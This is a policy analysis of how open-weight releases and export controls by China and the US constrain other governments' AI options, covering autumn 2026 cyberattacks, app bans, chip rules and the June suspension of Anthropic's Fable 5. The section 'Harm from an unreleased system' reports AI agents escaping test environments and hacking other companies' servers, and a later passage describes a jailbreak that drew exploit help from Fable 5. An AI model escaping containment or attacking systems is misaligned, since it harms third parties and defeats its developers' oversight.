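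Open-weight models can lag by fewer months without catching up in ability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 fewer months behind than earlier models but added that "the months are denser now". In the Lyptus study, the length of hacking task that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model 5.7 months behind handles tasks half as long as the leaders do. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lag would handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leaders do.

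There is some evidence of such acceleration. AISI has since built a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, got through in every completed run. Calendar time still limits how many repairs B's hospitals can finish, while the difference in ability determines how much better a defender with a hosted model can do than an attacker with a downloaded one.

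Hardware limits give B a little more time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of the best models within a year. Licensing data centres may therefore stay effective for no more than about a year for any given capability.

When a capability becomes downloadable, it may come with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Irregular got the same result for GLM-5.3 in its attack scenarios. People with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a higher refusal rate at release would mainly have hindered those without the skill or patience to do so.

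### Who uses the models

Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, is one measure of adoption. Chinese laboratories recently accounted for 75 per cent of the tokens (units of text) on the platform over two weeks, and American laboratories for 17 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights and that seven of those eight were Chinese.

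Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* cites an analysis that found Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be the most downloaded family of models in the world. Before January 2025, Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models.

American models lead in consumer use, however. UA.News also cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which they received more than 90 per cent of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. Their share of app downloads was 81 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Even on OpenRouter, providers of hosted-only models took 96 per cent of the revenue between May and September 2025.

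These figures are compatible because they describe different users and periods. Developers on OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, while most people use a familiar app. Token counts also give a lot of weight to heavy use at low prices. Between early January and mid-November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83 per cent.

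None of these shares measures how many people in B run a model that B's government cannot monitor. The shares are broken down by the developer's country, not the user's. A request sent through OpenRouter also goes to a host, which could keep records even if the model's weights are public. Download counts include private copies, but an automated system may download the same model many times, and one copy inside a company may serve thousands of people.

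The strongest models are also hard to run privately. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it requires at least 64 specialised processors. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the general index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 points below. For now, the users B would find hardest to monitor probably have much weaker models than those behind the headline figures.

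The most concrete evidence that model releases give other countries more options is the models those countries have built on Chinese weights. The Japanese company Rakuten based Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion project, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages, has built on Qwen.

Other countries have gained options without using Chinese weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that works on their phones without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open models and calls its report partly advocacy, so it had reason to choose encouraging examples.

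Few of these benefits seem to depend on having the newest model. DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, long before GLM-5.3, and a model that recognises cassava disease can fit on a phone. If other states get most of their gains from older or smaller models, they might lose fairly little from a delay of several months in releasing the most dangerous capabilities. The main exception would be defenders who need a current model to find flaws before attackers do.

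Japan, Singapore and Switzerland are also rich countries with skilled engineers, so their experience is weak evidence of what a poorer state could do with the same weights. Even where the skills exist, some organisations avoid Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons, and some governments restrict them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers had started using software frameworks that direct AI agents and were designed for testing an organisation's own defences. The NCSC said that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC did not say how many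 attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

The size of the rise is also unclear. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to the end of August 2026: 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These provide a baseline, but the November statement gave no comparable count for the autumn. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 computers running attack frameworks. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't show which models the computers use.

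Japan has more precise numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to *Double Trouble* (2026) from the website Nippon.com. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure doesn't separate them from the rest or identify those that used an open-weight model. There may also be fewer attacks than reports, since one intrusion at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports.

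Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August and the British rise began in September, so the release may have contributed to it. But attackers were also adopting the new frameworks, and some were buying access to hosted models, so the rise could have happened without the release.

The NCSC's account implies that AI has mainly made attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC said AI tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Open-weight models could still matter a great deal by lowering the price of using AI. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. But criminals who use stolen accounts don't pay the list price, so they may save less.

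The best-documented cases may not be representative of the models attackers use. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign of September 2025 in detail because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators would have had to find those machines or infer the model from traces on the victims' networks. A count of incidents in which the model is known would therefore probably understate the share of attacks that use open-weight models.

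### Harm from an unreleased system

Developing a model can affect others even if its weights are kept private. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. No outsider had misused the agents, and no state had allowed anyone to download them. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the breach, but a rule on how laboratories contain their tests might have.

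The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself during the breach. The model helped protect the company from the agents of an American developer that keeps its leading models private. One incident can't show that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers, but a count of attacks alone would miss this defensive use.

A government can still investigate a developer it can identify. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation of Z.ai, however, would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 from using it.

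### What attackers would have done otherwise

Even a perfect count of attacks that used open-weight models would not show how much harm the releases caused. For example, if attackers used such models in 1,000 attacks in a month, and 700 of these would have happened anyway with illegally resold access to a hosted model, the releases would have added 300 attacks. If defenders used the same models to stop 200 other attacks, the net increase would be 100. The British and Japanese statistics include none of these numbers.

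The answer also depends on whether we consider one company's decision or a whole country's policy. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, attackers could have kept using GLM-5.2 until November and then switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The release would then have given them the capability about three months early at most. This assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking, which a general index can't establish. If China had forbidden all its companies to publish weights, the best remaining open-weight model in December would have been Amazon's Ergo. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart in general ability, so even China's policy of allowing releases may have advanced the open-weight frontier by only about three months.

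That last estimate assumes that Amazon would have published Ergo anyway. UA.News describes the release as part of an effort by American companies to attract developers while Chinese models were gaining ground. Without the Chinese releases, Amazon might have published Ergo later or not at all, in which case the effect of China's policy was larger than estimated.

Better data could narrow the uncertainty. Investigators could record in incident reports which model an attacker used, whenever they can tell. Police who seize a computer running an attack framework could check whether it sends requests to a hosted model or runs its own copy. The NCSC says current frameworks are easy to detect, so security agencies could set up decoy systems and study the agents that attack them.

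Prices on the illegal market would help show whether attackers treat open-weight and hosted models as substitutes. If resold access to hosted models becomes cheaper just after a strong open-weight release, some buyers have probably switched. If the price doesn't change, the release may have attracted mostly new attackers, or hardly any attackers at all. Records of banned accounts would also help. A provider could tell investigators when it banned a group, and they could then check whether the group's attacks stopped, slowed or continued with a different model.

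A comparison of harm over time would need daily or weekly figures, because Z.ai and Moonshot AI published several strong models within a few months. It would also need a comparison group, such as frauds that gain little from AI, to account for a general rise in crime or reporting. To connect the results to a state's options, researchers would have to record how long its hospitals and utilities took to install security fixes. If these institutions would have remained unprotected for another year anyway, delaying the release by three months would have done little except delay the attacks.

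## Government decisions after another state's permissive choice

A government that loses an option because of a foreign AI policy will probably act differently sooner or later. It might drop a planned rule, or keep one that no longer achieves much. But a dropped rule is weak evidence of foreign influence, because governments also drop rules when they change their minds, run out of parliamentary time or give in to a domestic lobby. Ministers' stated reasons help a little, though ministers may blame foreign competition as an excuse or deny foreign pressure to avoid looking weak.

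The government decisions of 2025 and 2026 mainly relate to loss of enforcement and competitive pressure. In each case, the government may have lost the option, faced greater drawbacks in choosing it, or still had it but no longer wanted it.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use. It also offered the model through a free app that stored users' data in China. Within four weeks, four governments had acted against the app.

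| Government | Decision | Whom it bound | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | On 30 January the data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | The companies behind the app | They had said that European law did not apply to them |
| Taiwan | On 31 January the digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek | Agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Information could leak across the border |
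| Australia | On 4 February the home affairs department ordered DeepSeek's products off government systems | Federal government bodies | National security |
| South Korea | On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice | New users of the app | The app did not comply with privacy law |

None of the four tried to remove the weights from circulation. People in Rome and Seoul could still download R1 from Hugging Face, and by the end of January Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own servers.

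This mostly did not undermine enforcement. Italy and South Korea were worried about where personal data went, and a copy of R1 running on a computer in Milan sends nothing to China. The published weights let Italians use the model without the data transfers the authority objected to, which if anything made the restriction easier to bear.

South Korea's restriction also worked. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. DeepSeek was less cooperative with Italy, which depended more on Apple and Google, whose Italian app stores had stopped offering the app the day before the order. A regulator would have the same difficulty with any foreign service that denied being subject to its law, whether or not the model's weights were public.

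Australia and Taiwan acted largely as employers and owners of equipment when they restricted DeepSeek. A government can ban a program from its own computers, and can include local copies in the ban, however many copies exist elsewhere. Neither government tried to stop private citizens from using DeepSeek, so their decisions are not evidence of whether such a ban could have worked.

Published weights would have defeated a restriction with a different aim, such as protecting Taiwan's residents from the model's political slant or keeping the model from hackers. The slant comes with the weights, although users can train some of it away, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 with its own version of R1. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek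 model against organisations in 14 countries. Blocking an app in one country does not prevent such attacks. The four governments were not pursuing these aims in early 2025, so their record does not test the case in which open weights should weaken enforcement most.

### Washington's debate over Kimi K3

The United States came closer to such a test in 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Moonshot denied it. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, all of which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. They also discussed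 adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

The administration had already declined to do this once. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of several agencies had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off, at least partly to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the administration had still listed none of the laboratories over distillation.

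Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* describes a letter from 179 startups and founders, who argued that American leadership required continued access to the open models already available worldwide. Their argument is that an American ban would put American companies at a disadvantage if companies in Europe and Asia could still build on a cheap Chinese model. A second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also had the support of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Nvidia and Microsoft had more direct interests as well, since Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run and Microsoft rents out the servers.

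Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and so competes with free ones, signed neither letter. In a statement on open-weight models, it argued that the danger of an authoritarian government using powerful AI for war or repression does not depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret for the army.

The people who wanted to act against K3 had different aims. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, found that most officials saw a threat but did not agree on a response. Some wanted to punish alleged theft, and others feared attacks or long-term dependence on Chinese technology. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions but says the more plausible case for them is a trade argument that Chinese models are a form of dumping. A tariff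 or a purchasing ban might counter dumping reasonably well, but neither would stop a hacker in a third country.

### What a government can still control

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers vary considerably by point of control.

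Few people can run K3 themselves, so governments can conveniently regulate its use through the companies that host it. The Week's *AI* cites an Axios report that officials considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order would affect nearly every American business that uses K3 through a domestic cloud, but not foreign hosts or private copies of smaller models.

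Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the United States imposed sanctions banning dealings with Moonshot, the biggest American hosts might be unable to sign or pay for such an agreement. Washington could therefore remove K3 from many American servers without regulating model weights.

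A government could also forbid businesses to use a model, wherever they run it. As with any ban, banks and hospitals would be much more likely to comply than private individuals or criminals.

The United States may lack the legal authority to do even this much. The Entity List formally controls what others supply to a listed company, and a business that has already downloaded K3 need not supply Moonshot with anything. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) nevertheless describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it excluded models whose weights were public.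 The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Sharma adds that an actual ban on downloads may be unlawful.

Whether to restrict commercial users therefore depends mainly on legal authority and the disadvantage to American startups. Congress could grant the authority, but the startups would lose a cheap model that their foreign competitors could still use.

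According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence budget bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Government purchasing rules can also affect which models private companies use. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software built on a restricted model, so an American company that used Kimi in an accounting product could lose its government customers. A section of the Senate's defence bill would cover "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, merging or distilling restricted ones. Zhou expects that companies with federal customers may avoid Chinese models before any such law passes.

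However, a derivative is hard to recognise from outside. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that only an inspection of Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration files revealed that it was built on a DeepSeek model. A supplier that kept such files private would be harder to check.

A government can impose liability for damage a model does. This works on companies with assets in the country, meaning hosts and commercial users. It might also work on a foreign developer that wants local customers. Z.ai, for instance, sells its models through Amazon's cloud (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but recommends that their developers have the same duty as other developers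 to reduce foreseeable risks.

It is difficult to decide who should be liable after several people have modified a model. If every host were liable for whatever its customers did, hosts might drop all open models, even harmless ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

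**Chips.** Unlike these measures, which all affect people who use an existing model, chip controls affect the developer's next model. The United States had long banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance" to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

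VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was already late, and a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until 2027. But Z.ai and DeepSeek have been preparing to train on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

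If the delays happen, chip controls will give every state more time before attackers can download the next capability, which no host rule or purchasing ban can do. Few governments other than the United States could impose such controls. Italy, for example, has no chip industry on which Moonshot depends. A state in that position can still regulate its hosts, companies and public bodies, but whether it can wait depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. The American rule also puts new licence requirements on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), so some of the states that gain time will also find it harder to buy chips.

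### Rules delayed in London, Brussels and Ottawa

Competitive pressure is harder to detect than a loss of enforcement because a government under pressure regulates less. Britain, the European Union and Canada all postponed or abandoned AI rules in 2025, for different reasons.

Britain's new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, this time because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, over which the House of Lords had been holding up other legislation. Officially, the government remained committed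 to legislating and was still refining its proposals, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

Policy abroad probably did make the British bill harder to pursue. But according to the Guardian, part of the pressure came from the risk of annoying the American government, which is different from having to compete with looser American rules. If the United States had had equally loose rules but no interest in what Britain did, the British government would have faced less pressure. The copyright dispute was domestic and could have delayed the bill even if no other country had been developing AI.

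The EU already had a law, the AI Act, under which duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would postpone these duties to December 2027 at the latest. It would also move the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

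The Commission's main practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European business. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission at first refused. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Financial Times in February 2025 that Brussels was easing its digital rules to make Europe more competitive, not because of American pressure.

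Dietsch and Rixen's question about tax cuts also applies to the EU's delay. Would the EU have done the same without competition from other countries? Late standards would have been a good reason for some delay even then. The high-risk duties also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a Chinese or American developer gains no exemption there from lax rules at home. European companies could still become less competitive in other markets, or adopt AI more slowly than their rivals. Competition may therefore explain the length of the delay better than it explains why there was a delay at all. The EU also kept the duties in law, so its option to impose them was postponed more than lost.

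Canada has acknowledged foreign influence most plainly. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 for a wholly domestic reason, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not revive it. In June 2025 he said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. According to the Canadian Press, he explained that it was hard for Canada to regulate on its own because there was a lot of leakage, and that the United States and China did not want to accept any constraint.

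The complaint about leakage concerns enforcement as well as competition. It implies that a strict Canadian law would achieve less because the technology comes from elsewhere. Solomon said that Canada would have to assemble regulation in steps, not that regulation was impossible, and he still wanted to protect privacy. Canada's record therefore shows, at most, that foreign permissiveness made one broad law seem hardly worthwhile to a government that also had economic reasons to prefer a lighter one.

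### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Governments might also give up rules that would have burdened them very little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. When several countries act on this belief, each loses its own safeguards and is exposed to the others' lack of them. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that states are rivals and asks whether deregulation would make them safer even then.

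Deregulation makes a country more secure only if three assumptions hold. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that capabilities spread too fast for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Against this, Abiri cites companies that say good governance streamlines their work, and research on environmental rules, which tends to find small effects on competitiveness. The third is that a country with a lead and no safeguards is more secure. Abiri thinks it would instead face more disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

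The argument about speed is good but incomplete. Even a lead of a few months can be worth having, especially when models improve quickly in that time. Rapid diffusion means that a careful state gives up little by going slower, because it can soon catch up. Other countries' models also reach it soon, which weakens the protection its own rules provide. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that a country loses little through restraint than for the claim that one country's restraint is effective.

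Most of the evidence on regulatory costs comes from other industries. Carmakers had to meet the emissions standards of the markets where they sold their cars, so they gained little by moving their factories. Some rules apply to an AI laboratory because of where it trains its models, so it might save more by moving, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

If Abiri is right about the costs, governments yield to competitive pressure largely because of mistaken beliefs. A government that drops a testing requirement because it expects to fall behind gives up an option that was still effective. It may also be mistaken about its rivals. China, for example, has strict content controls and a licensing regime for AI services. A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare lists among the fallacies of American policy the idea that the United States cannot risk regulating because China will not.

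Legislatures don't always accept the argument from competition. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state-level AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the country would lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### Rules that survived

South Korea wants to be one of the world's three leading AI powers but has still regulated AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general race to the bottom. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to label some AI-generated content and to manage risks in "high-impact" uses. It also requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative.

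The Korean government kept the law's penalties light. It promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The act's safety duties for the largest models apply from 10²⁶ computing operations in training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached that threshold, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. If those estimates are right, the duties did not cover K3. South Korea could still legislate, but this part of its law would do little about the open-weight models that most worried other governments.

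The EU's rules for general-purpose models are stricter, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as originally scheduled. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold low enough to cover the largest Chinese models if Epoch AI's estimates are right. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from the duties that apply to such models.

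The EU regulated the companies with the most powerful models despite competitive pressure. But its new powers will probably work much better against a company such as OpenAI, which has European customers to lose, than against published weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. If Moonshot withdrew K3, copies would remain on private computers across Europe, and if it refused, the Commission could threaten only whatever business Moonshot wanted to do there.

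Chinese releases do seem to have changed American policy on openness. Politicians and companies responded to K3 by calling for better American open models, and in October the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection AI published its first open model. This is also competitive pressure, but it pushes towards publishing more.

### China as the releasing state

Beijing had several reasons for allowing open release. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at little cost to China, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to models that people already use. It also lets Chinese ministries, banks and military units run models offline. China's policy was thus partly a reaction to American chip controls, so it is difficult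 to identify one state as the source of the pressure on all the others.

China also has a foreign-policy reason to support open models. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Shanghai-based organization promises to help developing countries obtain AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that receive open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. If that happened, recipients would lose some of their freedom to set their own rules. So far this is one scholar's hope, since downloading a model doesn't oblige a government to copy Chinese law, and many of these countries also use American cloud services.

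Governments also have to consider how the United States will react. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. According to Sharma, it retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. China's permissive policy had given Malaysia this option, but the United States deterred it from publicizing the system, though not necessarily from using it.

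By May 2026, Chinese scholars were debating how much openness was safe. At a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court that month, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only register basic models, would submit frontier models to a security assessment, and would in principle not publish models that bear on national security. A senior engineer at Z.ai, however, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changed little, because few people had the computers to run them at a threatening scale.

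On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model passed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk lists these as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on some measure of performance, usage or safety. The ministry would ban exports of some technologies outright, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

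China's proposed export controls exempt models that are already public, so they would not cover K3, even though it has more than two trillion parameters. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised new open-source projects automatic licences on registration. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. The proposal could therefore briefly speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities that it is meant to slow.

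AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. This is the opposite of what a country with Italy's worries about data would want. Under the draft, Italians could freely send their prompts to a server in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install the same model on a server in Milan.

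Interim registration began at once. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. That suggests the government did not intend to end open release. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), written before the draft, had argued that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, interpreted the controls as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

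Some companies restricted their releases while the export ban was still a proposal. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the proposed ban, although Alibaba also had a commercial motive and had kept an earlier flagship closed to sell access to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December.

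## How restrictive choices also limit other states

China's draft controls would keep some models from leaving the country. A government worried about attacks on its hospitals might welcome this, but one that had planned to run the next large Chinese model on its own computers would lose that option. If state B may complain when state A's permissive policy removes an option, it should also be able to complain when a strict policy does so, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way. The United States provided the clearest test in June 2026.

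### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it until further notice to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

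Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, reported that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are probably compatible, since a letter can name a legal category of risk without giving evidence for it.

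The order was also much broader than the stated fear. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, and that nobody had used such grounds before for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export.

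Anthropic believed that the immediate cause of the US directive to suspend access was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new models.

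Anthropic later gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same flaws in its tests, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could obtain. If that is correct, the jailbreak added almost no capability beyond what was already available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

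On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

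The restored Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users in France and Britain therefore got a slightly stricter product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with a government they didn't elect.

### What Britain and Europe could do

The British government spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. One anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, and Britain did not receive one. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation closely.

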